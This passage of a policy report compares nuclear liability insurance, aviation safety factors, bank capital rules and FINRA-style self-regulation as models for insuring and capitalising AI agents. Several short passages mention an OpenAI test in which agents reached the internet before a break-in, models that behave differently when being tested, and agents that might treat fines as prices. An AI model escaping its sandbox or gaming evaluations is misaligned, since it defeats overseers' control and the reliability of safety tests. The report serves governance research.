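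NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the current two-layer system. Each reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer. In 2025 this cost about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer is worth about $15 billion, and no operator pays into it until an accident happens. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide up to $16.3 billion.

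An accident that did $4 billion of damage would leave $3.5 billion for the second layer, or about $37 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $370 million even if its own plants had run perfectly. It would not have to pay all of this at once, because payments are limited to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The limit protects operators from a sudden bill, but if damage used up the whole second layer, victims might wait more than six years for the last of the money.

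Victims know whom to claim against because the reactor's owner bears all the liability to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. The owner also gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurance staff paid evacuated families' living expenses in advance. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, half of the private cover then available. No American accident has required the second layer of cover.

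### Reasons to watch one another

Sharing losses weakens a reactor owner's incentive to take care, although the owner would still lose a very expensive plant in an accident. In the $4 billion example, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $37 million per reactor towards the second layer as everyone else, so about 99% of that layer's cost falls on the other reactors. But sharing losses also gives the other owners a direct financial reason to find out who runs a reactor badly and to press for improvement.

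Nuclear operators watch one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the shared payments probably don't explain why they founded it in 1979. The most an operator could owe then was $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. Fear that another accident would end the whole industry was a much stronger motive.

According to Trout, the insurers also inspect each site and add a surcharge to the premium if they find problems, and these surcharges match the NRC's own findings fairly well. Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to work out the accident rate insurers were assuming. It was about one case of serious core damage in 400 years of running a reactor, while the main government study had estimated one in 20,000. A later review of actual events found that the insurers, who would have to pay for an accident, had estimated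 the risk more accurately than the government study, despite having almost no loss data.

### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics call the limit on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether taxpayers should cover any of the rest, and victims would bear whatever remained.

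The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is, which nobody knows well. If a site has a one in 10,000 chance of one each year, the expected damage above the limit is $4.2 million a year, nearly three times the average site's insurance premium. If the chance is one in a million, it is $42,000 a year.

Supporters reply that the Act makes compensation certain and fast. They could add that an operator with assets of $5 billion could never pay $16 billion on its own, so the shared fund gives victims more than an ordinary lawsuit would. But this justifies only the fund, not the limit, since a law could require the fund and leave the operator liable for the rest. Japan has no limit on operators' liability. The owner of Fukushima still needed help from the government, but the law didn't let it stop paying at a fixed amount.

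For reactors below 100 megawatts, the subsidy is explicit. Their owners are exempt from the second layer and need at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government pays for further damage, up to a total of $560 million.

### Why aircraft must be 1.5 times as strong as necessary

The limit load is the highest load that engineers expect an aircraft's structure to meet in service, for example in the worst expected gust. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010), the structure must bear this load without lasting damage, and 1.5 times this load for at least three seconds without breaking.

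Aviation's safety factor of 1.5 came from experience rather than theory. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) traces it to the US Army Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a general design requirement in 1934. In the early 1920s the usual factor had been about 2, and engineers disagreed about what it meant. The Air Corps settled on 1.5 because, by the 1930s, engineers could see that aircraft with that implied factor were flying safely. The evidence is against some engineers' belief that the number comes from the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that bends it permanently. The Air Corps chose 1.5 before it began to use the alloy in question, and the ratio for a common aircraft steel of the time was below 1.3.

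Engineers can now model the loads on an aircraft far better than they could in 1934, which improves their estimate of the limit load, but the safety factor is meant for flights whose loads exceed that estimate. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, but landed safely.

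A smaller safety factor would also save less than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues use older aluminium aircraft to estimate the saving, and give a simple way to calculate the added risk. The table shows the risk calculated with their method for loads that follow a bell curve and exceed the limit load about once in 740 cases.

| Factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load exceeds the structure's strength |
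|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 1 in 290,000 |
| 1.4 | 4% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 1 in 11,000 |

In this model, cutting the structure's weight by 4% makes failure about four times as likely. NASA accepts a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, where weight matters more, and compensates with other precautions, such as adjusting a rocket's flight software on launch day.

Civil engineers now give each kind of load its own safety factor. For a steel floor beam, they typically multiply the building's own weight by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture by 1.6, because the second is harder to predict, and count only 90% of the steel's strength. If the building's weight puts a load of 15 on the beam and people and furniture add 5, the beam needs a strength of 29. If the loads are reversed, it needs 33. A single factor of 1.5 would require 30 in both cases, which is slightly more than the first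 beam needs but too little for the second.

Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, want aircraft and spacecraft designers to adopt this approach, and they explain why designers haven't done so. Setting the factors for steel buildings took seven years of research. Someone would also have to state how often a structure may fail, an uncomfortable decision that a single safety factor lets everyone avoid. NASA had never stated this for its spacecraft.

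### What the factor doesn't cover

The factor of 1.5 covers unexpectedly high loads and small variations in the thickness of parts. It doesn't protect against a mistaken calculation, a bad design or a missing bolt, although people often treat it as if it did. Zipay and colleagues describe how some spacecraft engineers came to use a factor of 2 as a reason not to test a structure at all, a practice they call unacceptable because a high factor doesn't help if the engineer has misunderstood where the load goes.

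Software creates another gap because flight-control systems now affect how much load a structure has to bear, so a software failure can make the original limit load wrong. Since September 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has required makers of new airliner designs to account for this. European regulators introduced a similar rule in 2005. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which stronger wings would not have prevented (a later section discusses how regulators certified that aircraft).

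### The margins compared

| | Insurers' capital | Price-Anderson | Factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the margin depends on | A modelled bad year | The insurance on offer and the number of reactors | The highest expected load |
| Loss data when regulators set it | Plenty on ordinary claims, little on extreme years | Almost none | Experience with aircraft already flying |
| Who pays for it | Owners, and customers through premiums | Operators up to the limit, then taxpayers or victims | Makers and airlines, through extra weight and fuel |
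| If a firm lacks the margin | A plan, then corrective orders, then loss of control or licence | The NRC can stop the reactor | The regulator refuses to certify the design |
| If an event uses it up | Policyholders or a protection fund lose money | Congress decides what happens | The structure may break |

The $16.3 billion in the Price-Anderson Act is the sum of what insurers will cover and what Congress thinks operators can afford. This amount is easy to set without data, but because it isn't based on an estimate of how bad an accident could be, the public can't tell from it whether the money would be enough.

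### When a fixed margin works

Loss data matter less than whether someone outside the firm can check the quantity being regulated. Congress had almost no loss data for reactors, and the Air Corps had no theory behind its safety factor of 1.5. An inspector can load a wing until it breaks, or confirm that a $500 million policy exists. An insurer's capital requirement is harder to check because it depends on a model, and no comparable test exists for how much harm an AI agent might do.

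The risk also has to stay roughly the same after the regulator sets the margin. An aircraft's structure is fixed when it leaves the factory, and its maker has to seek approval for major changes. Insurers face more change, and the EU now requires them to guard against relying too much on past data when they estimate climate risks. AI agents change faster still. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect models based on past losses to lag behind what agents can do. A margin of 1.5 times last year's worst loss would offer little protection if this year's agents had access to ten times as much money.

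A regulator without good data needs some other way to limit the worst case. A bank that buys bitcoin can lose no more than the price it paid. Losses from an agent that can only make payments could be limited to the balance of the account. Losses from an agent that can copy medical records or attack other companies' servers have no such limit, so the law would have to specify who pays for losses beyond the margin. The Price-Anderson Act does this only partly for nuclear accidents.

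A regulator who can't measure the risk precisely will often require a larger margin than necessary, so even an excessive margin must also be affordable. Airlines can afford a structure that is 4% heavier, but a rule that made a useful agent ten times as expensive would push its users towards agents the rule doesn't cover, much as strict bank capital rules can push lending towards lenders that aren't banks.

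Finally, the consequence of a breach has to be set in advance. The American insurance ladder does this best, because each step pairs a numerical threshold with an action. In the OpenAI incident, by contrast, no rule required anyone to stop the test after an alert.

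## Capital, insurance and reserve requirements for AI agents

Suppose a company with assets of $50 million runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. That would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so society gains more than the safeguard costs. But the company can't lose more than the $50 million it owns, so halving the chance is worth only $0.25 million a year to its owners, and they don't buy the safeguard.

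Compulsory insurance can change their decision if the premium depends on the risk. Before the insurer's expenses and profit, each $100 million of cover costs the company $1 million a year without the safeguard and $0.5 million with it. The saving on the premium alone exceeds the cost of the safeguard once the cover exceeds $400 million. The company also risks its own assets on any harm above the cover, which lowers the threshold to about $350 million.

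| Cover | Saved on the premium | Saved on the firm's own losses | Does the firm spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0.25 million | No |
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | No |
| $500 million | $2.5 million | $0.25 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $5 million | 0 | Yes |
| $1 billion, same premium for every firm | 0 | 0 | No |

With a flat premium, the victims receive full compensation, but the company has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

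A capital requirement of more than $400 million would also make the safeguard worth buying, because the owners would have that much to lose. But this company would have to raise another $350 million and keep it available for an accident expected once a century. An insurer can use the same money to cover many companies, as long as they don't all have accidents at once.

Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that firms that can't pay damages have become a more pressing problem in the United States because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety.

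### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Insurers can counter moral hazard by charging careless customers more, leaving part of each loss with the customer, carrying out inspections, or refusing cover. Trout examines when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes, and concludes that insurers work hardest at preventing losses when they have a few large customers, when a single loss could be enormous, and when they face little competition. Competition discourages this work because when one insurer pays for safety research that lowers its customers' risk, a rival that paid for none of it can win those customers with lower premiums.

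Negligence cases often depend on industry practice, so a dominant insurer may save money by keeping the usual standard of care low. Strict liability removes that incentive because a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Trout uses these findings to compare two kinds of insurance mandate. A broad mandate would require many developers and deployers to each buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would compete for the business and mostly wait to see what losses occurred. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest technology companies would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and have no independent reason to question its safety decisions.

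Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including some that ordinary policies exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be a captive insurer.

No such cover is on sale. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer cover of up to several hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Policymakers would therefore have to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't.

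A mutual insurer returns its surplus to its members, so its coverage should cost less. It could also borrow their engineers, which would help with the shortage of expertise outside the industry. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), who works for the same AI insurance company as Trout, proposes that a mutual enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. The plan would give developers a financial reason to monitor one another, much like the one American nuclear operators have, but members would have to disclose their failures to direct competitors.

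The narrow mandate would not help with the $50 million company, which rents its model from someone else. At a premium of 6 to 10%, $400 million of cover would cost it $24 million to $40 million a year, compared with $4 million if the insurer charged only for the expected loss. A mandate on those terms would put the company out of business instead of making it safer. That might be the right outcome for a firm that can do $1 billion of harm, but it would also close firms whose risk the insurer had merely failed to measure.

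Inability to pay is a smaller problem among the largest AI developers. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Based on 2025 figures, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI's survival would depend on whether investors put in more money or pulled out. Trout had not expected this result and concluded that insurance would do more good by correcting other problems: developers race for market share, founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals.

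### An insurance market for ordinary agents

Most businesses that use agents already have some insurance against the agents' mistakes, but often neither they nor their insurers know how much. Older cyber and liability policies may cover an agent's error because nobody thought to exclude it. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and warn that insurers are not charging for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

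Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which protects them but leaves their customers without cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help reverse this trend. Trout and colleagues believe that policies explicitly covering AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars, are possible by 2030 if the industry builds eight things, which they call a stack:

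| Part of the stack | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Incident data | A shared database, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents |
| Catastrophe models | Scenarios in which many agents fail together |
| Standards | Prescriptive standards for agents and accredited auditors |
| Contracts | Clear wording on which AI losses a policy covers |
| Choice of customers | Tests in which someone tries to make the agent fail |
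| Pricing | Test scores and safeguards as a substitute for past losses |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests and help with repairs |
| Claims | Approved technical experts and a forensic report before any major settlement |

Standards, audits and insurance depend on one another. An insurer can't use an audit to set a price until a standard exists, and few firms will pay for audits that don't lower their premiums. Insurers have solved a similar problem before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, because they were paying for fires caused by electricity.

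Many of the contributors have a commercial interest in the plan. Four work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and others for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon, all of which could profit from a larger market. Contributors also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need cover themselves. The forecast for 2030 therefore warrants the most caution. The report's account of the risks is more credible because it makes the insurance harder to sell. The report finds that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe.

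The report also advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. An ordinary business could then insure against its own agent's mistakes but not against a flaw in the model that thousands of other businesses also use.

### Escrow and collateral for single transactions

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard that attaches financial protection to each job an agent does. Other trades use similar protections. A builder may have to provide a performance bond, which pays the client if the work isn't finished, and a trader has to deposit money against possible losses.

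For a job such as preparing slides, the user risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the agent's provider once the work passes an agreed check. Escrow isn't enough if the agent has to control the user's money before anyone can check the result, as in trading. In that case, the standard lets the user buy protection from an underwriter, who sets a price, may require the provider to deposit collateral, and repays the user if a failure defined in the contract occurs.

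Suppose a user gives an agent $10,000 to change into euros for a $20 fee, and there is a 0.1% chance that the agent loses all of it. If only the fee is held in escrow, a provider that halves this chance saves an average of one cent per job. If the provider also has to deposit $3,000 of collateral, halving the chance saves it another $1.50 on average. An underwriter that covers the remaining $7,000 must charge at least $7 to break even at the 0.1% risk.

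Hua and colleagues simulated a market of users, providers and underwriters to study how settlement rules trade off protection for users against providers' willingness to take part. They supplied the risks and contract terms as inputs, so the simulation tests the settlement rules but not whether an underwriter can price an agent's failures. The paper's authors include people from t54.ai and Virtuals, two firms that work on payments between agents.

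*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a way to settle claims with less judgement. Before anyone uses the agent, its provider deposits a reserve and registers a promise that software can check, for example that an email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The system records what the agent does and stores a digital fingerprint of the record on a blockchain, so that the provider can't change the record undetected. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a challenge. A verifier then checks the record against the promise, and the system automatically pays a valid claim from whatever remains in the reserve.

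Both schemes suit small, frequent transactions, where the parties can define failure beforehand. Software cannot check a promise as broad as "the agent will harm nobody". The schemes protect the person who hired the agent, so a company in Hugging Face's position, which has no contract with the provider, could not file a claim under either scheme.

### Assets held by the agents themselves

Every proposal so far assumes that a person or company is responsible for the agent. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers agents that nobody can trace to a responsible owner, for instance because the owner has died, lives beyond the reach of the courts or hides behind a shell company. Pearson explores whether such agents should have to hold assets that a court could seize. Agents can't legally own anything today, although President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting them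 own and run companies.

The threat of losing money would influence an agent only if the agent kept the same identity over time and acted to protect its money, and if courts could reach that money. Identity is the hardest condition to meet because an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, and its operator, or the agent itself, can copy it, change the model or restart it under another name.

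*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a registered "A-corp", a legal entity that holds assets and a cryptographic key, which avoids the need to define what counts as one agent. An agent would have to present the A-corp's credentials in any economically significant transaction, and businesses would have to check them. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, similarly proposes registering agents in tiers and requiring bonds, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

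Pearson points out that an A-corp still needs a human owner on record, which an untraceable agent lacks. Requiring capital for registration also creates a paradox, because an agent with no owner would have to earn or borrow the money before it could legally register. If an agent can act through several entities, or without using its credentials, a court may seize one entity's assets without affecting the program that caused the harm.

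Financial penalties might make an agent's behaviour worse. An agent trained to avoid an action because it is wrong might start to treat the fine as a price worth paying. Among many agents, those that pursued money most aggressively would end up with the most. The case for using an agent's money to compensate victims is more convincing. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay its victims even if nobody can find the owner, and this works whether or not the threat deters anyone. Seizing an agent's money would help its victims only if the agent had enough of it where a court could reach it.

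### Bank-style buffers for developers

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes rules modelled on bank capital requirements, with safeguards in place of capital, for the systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production. The riskier a system looks, the stronger the "buffer" of safeguards it would need. A buffer might include isolating the system from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or adding independent audits.

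Mehta proposes three measurements. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a badly behaved model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A is how autonomous the model is and R is how many other systems it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most extreme case in the industry. If a model has a C of 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5, its score is 4 × 10²⁵. Connecting it to more systems, so that R rises to 1, doubles the score.

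Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have tested the model. Each hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access. Mehta suggests, as placeholders, a weight of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for customer access, so 500 hours of testing by a fully independent team with customer access would count as 100. An alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model follows its safety rules under attack and during long tasks.

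Developers whose failure would affect the whole industry would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do. Requirements would also tighten when the industry's abilities grew unusually fast. An index based mainly on recent growth in compute-at-risk would trigger this tightening, and tests of dangerous capabilities would give faster warnings. The authority in charge would have to respond to the index publicly but could use its own judgement.

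A separate reporting system would address the risk that people may discover a danger and no one acts on it. Developers and outside researchers would report warning signs to a government coordinator, which would pass them to specialist groups with plans agreed in advance. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that NIST's AI centre do the technical work. Neither body can require reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

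Under the proposal, the team in the OpenAI incident that saw agents reach the internet in late May could have reported this to people outside the company who had a plan for that event. The compute-at-risk score would have been less useful. A model sealed in a sandbox has an R close to zero, so its score is very small however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for powerful models and requires a new score whenever a system's reach changes, but the people running OpenAI's test did not know that its reach had changed.

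Another weakness is that A is measured relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, A would stay the same for all of them, and only the other inputs could raise the requirements. Developers would also supply much of the data, and they might report lower risk to reduce their requirements, as banks lowered their risk estimates once their capital depended on them.

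### What to measure

Capital rules for banks start with the dollar value of a bank's assets, but agents have no comparable unit. Counting agents doesn't work, because one agent can start a thousand others for a single task. The amount of money an agent controls is a good measure for payments but doesn't account for its access to medical records.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) agree that banks, suppliers and regulators lack a shared way to describe an agent's risk. Hsu once headed the US regulator of national banks. Their draft proposes a standard profile for each agent in the setting where a firm uses it. The profile states how autonomous the agent is, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The tiers of autonomy range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act without approval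 inside limits that software enforces.

The firm claims that the agent works reliably within these boundaries, and a tester can disprove the claim, for example by finding that the agent has permission to do something on the prohibited list. The firm may at first only assert the claim, then test the agent in its own systems, and later have an independent assessor repeat the tests. Failing a safety minimum blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is excellent. A new model or tool can also invalidate a profile.

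An insurer can use a profile to decide whether to offer cover, but not to estimate how large a loss would be. A regulator could therefore make a profile a condition of using an agent much more easily than it could turn one into a capital ratio. Such a condition may be enough for the $50 million company. If a profile showed that its agents could not reach the systems through which they might do $1 billion of harm, the company would no longer need $400 million of cover.

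### Pricing without past losses

Insurers have almost no record of serious losses from agents, and what they have becomes outdated quickly. They have covered new risks before, though, and nuclear insurers set surprisingly good prices without an accident record. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same for the most severe AI risks. That exercise would at least force insurers to write down their assumptions, which experts could then dispute.

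*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates losses for insurers by combining records of an agent's ordinary work with information about where a firm uses the agent and what the firm's customers stand to lose. This should work well for frequent mistakes. Rare disasters provide less data, but near misses can help. OpenAI's records showed agents reaching the internet weeks before the break-in, and an insurer with access to those records could have raised the premium or threatened to withdraw cover.

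Insurers can use test results as another substitute for data on past losses, but some models behave differently when they are being tested. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to pass any test that affected their premiums.

### Many agents on one model

Insurance is cheap when accidents at different firms are unrelated. For example, 100 companies like the one at the start of this section might each have $400 million of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a claim that uses all of it. If the accidents are independent, an insurer with $1.6 billion available ($16 million per company, including that year's premiums) can pay every claim in at least 99.5% of years, which is the EU's standard for insurers.

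Now suppose all 100 companies use the same model, and a flaw in it makes their agents fail together once in a hundred years. Each company's risk is unchanged, but the insurer needs $40 billion, or $400 million per company. Each company would need the same amount if it held the capital itself, so insurance loses its main advantage.

The real market is closer to this second case than insurers would like. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Shared software can have the same effect inside a single firm. Hsu and colleagues note that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. If the platform granted overly broad permissions, every agent on it would have the same fault, and none of the agents' profiles would show it. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a separate profile for the platform, and a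 breach of its limits would invalidate the profile of every agent that relies on it.

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover. The company has also promised some customers uncapped compensation, and its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

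Trout and colleagues suggest covering losses on this scale through a mutual insurer for developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These arrangements would provide more money for claims, but they wouldn't make agents less likely to fail at the same time. Insurers could also charge more for agents that depend on a widely used model. That would give businesses a reason to use different models, though a firm might then pick a less safe model because it was less widely used and so cheaper to insure.

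A large disaster could do further damage if insurers withdrew afterwards, as they did from terrorism cover after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues estimate that about $100 billion of direct damage from AI could, in the worst case, cost several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because businesses would stop work they could no longer insure.

### Harms that money cannot repair

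A failed bank owes its depositors money, so its capital can help cover their losses. Pearson contrasts this with an agent that publishes a client's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again. The problem is more serious when an agent causes deaths.

Financial requirements can still prevent such harms. In the worked example, the insured company buys the safeguard before anyone is hurt, and it would do so even if the $1 billion represented injuries instead of property damage. Courts already put a value on injuries and deaths. But if they undervalue a type of harm, or the victims can't prove who caused it, the premium will be too low.

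No insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout answers that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce related larger risks. Trout has also suggested that the government charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that private insurance cannot cover. The premiums would act as a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety. But officials would have to estimate risks that insurers decline to price. To prevent a harm that must never happen, directly limiting what an agent can do is more dependable than giving developers a financial incentive to be careful.

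### What financial supervisors say about agents in banks

Banks hold capital for operational losses such as fraud and failed computer systems, and an agent's mistakes would normally fall into this category. Basel III calculates the amount mainly from a bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses. A bank that gave agents control of its payments would therefore need no extra capital until its income grew or it recorded losses.

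US regulators have so far dealt with agents through guidance. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risk of relying on faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks must still decide for themselves how to control agents. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face criticism for that alone.

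Banks had detailed official guidance on statistical models that predict loan defaults, but not on agents that could approve loans. Hsu and colleagues argue that this made it harder for supervisors to compare banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in a bulletin on the guidance that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on agentic AI (OCC, 2026).

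The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. But the OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, which leaves little room for a capital charge aimed at agents. It also does not require banks to add up their AI risks. The April guidance does recommend looking at combined risk for ordinary models, including those that rely on the same data or assumptions, and agents that share a model need this check at least as much.

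State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

The Bank of England has gone further in questioning whether existing rules are enough. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) worries that trading agents may react to the same event in the same way and make a market panic worse. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents cause this herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide switch to limit or stop trading.

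Seers wrote for Reuters that the speech could mark a change of course, after the Bank had said for years that existing rules were sufficient. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, though Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Breeden asked whether important banks need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their main systems from nothing. She did not ask banks to hold more capital against agents. Deposit insurance and loss-absorbing debt help when a bank runs out of money, but they can't restart its computers after a cyberattack. One bank could also take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022.

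*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. American regulators were asking banks whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

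## Industry bodies under public supervision

Stockbrokers in the United States fund a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces most of the everyday rules for their trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, has to approve those rules and can change them. Lawyers call a body like FINRA a self-regulatory organisation. In 2026, AI companies, the US Treasury and several scholars proposed something similar for AI.

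### How FINRA works

A 1938 law let American brokers form an association with the power to discipline its members. Membership was originally optional, but since 1983 it has been mandatory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public. FINRA took over the association's work in 2007. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

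When FINRA makes a minor change to its rules, the change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. For a major change, FINRA publishes a proposal, the public can comment on it, and the SEC decides whether to approve it. The law gives the SEC at most 240 days after publication to decide, and if the SEC misses that deadline, the rule takes effect. By comparison, the first European technical standard under the AI Act took 41 months.

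FINRA's inspectors visit each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky they think it is. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

One of FINRA's cases involved software that made decisions with little human direction. Robinhood, a trading app, used programs it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options (risky contracts on future share prices). The bots approved thousands of people who didn't meet the firm's own criteria. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and made it pay customers about $12.6 million for this, as well as for system failures and misleading information. FINRA's members already had a duty to check customers before approving them for options, so FINRA did not need a new rule about bots.

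A voluntary industry group can't stop a firm from leaving, even if its rules are as good as FINRA's. A chemical company that the trade association expelled from Responsible Care could have kept making chemicals, whereas a broker that FINRA expels has to close. FINRA's members also have some protection from antitrust law, and they can appeal to a public authority if competitors use the rules against them.

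Courts limit how private bodies may use such powers. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI industry body that ordered a developer to withdraw a model might face the same objection, so its supervising agency would need to be able to review orders within days.

### Where supervised self-regulation has failed

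In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz found in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

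FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police these dealers. In 1996, an SEC investigation found that it had failed to do so and had let the dealers influence it too much. The SEC then made it give more board seats to people from outside the industry. Two economists had exposed the practice using price data before either the industry body or the SEC acted.

Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known fraud of its kind, was a member and former officer of the same association. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings about him, so the case doesn't show that direct government supervision would have worked better.

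In September 2026 Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research organisation, looked to financial crises for evidence about self-regulation. Before the 2008 crisis, FINRA's powers covered the brokerage firms inside the big investment banks, but no law put the parent companies under a regulator. From 2004 the SEC supervised five of these parents under a programme they could join or leave freely. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to avoid collapse. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

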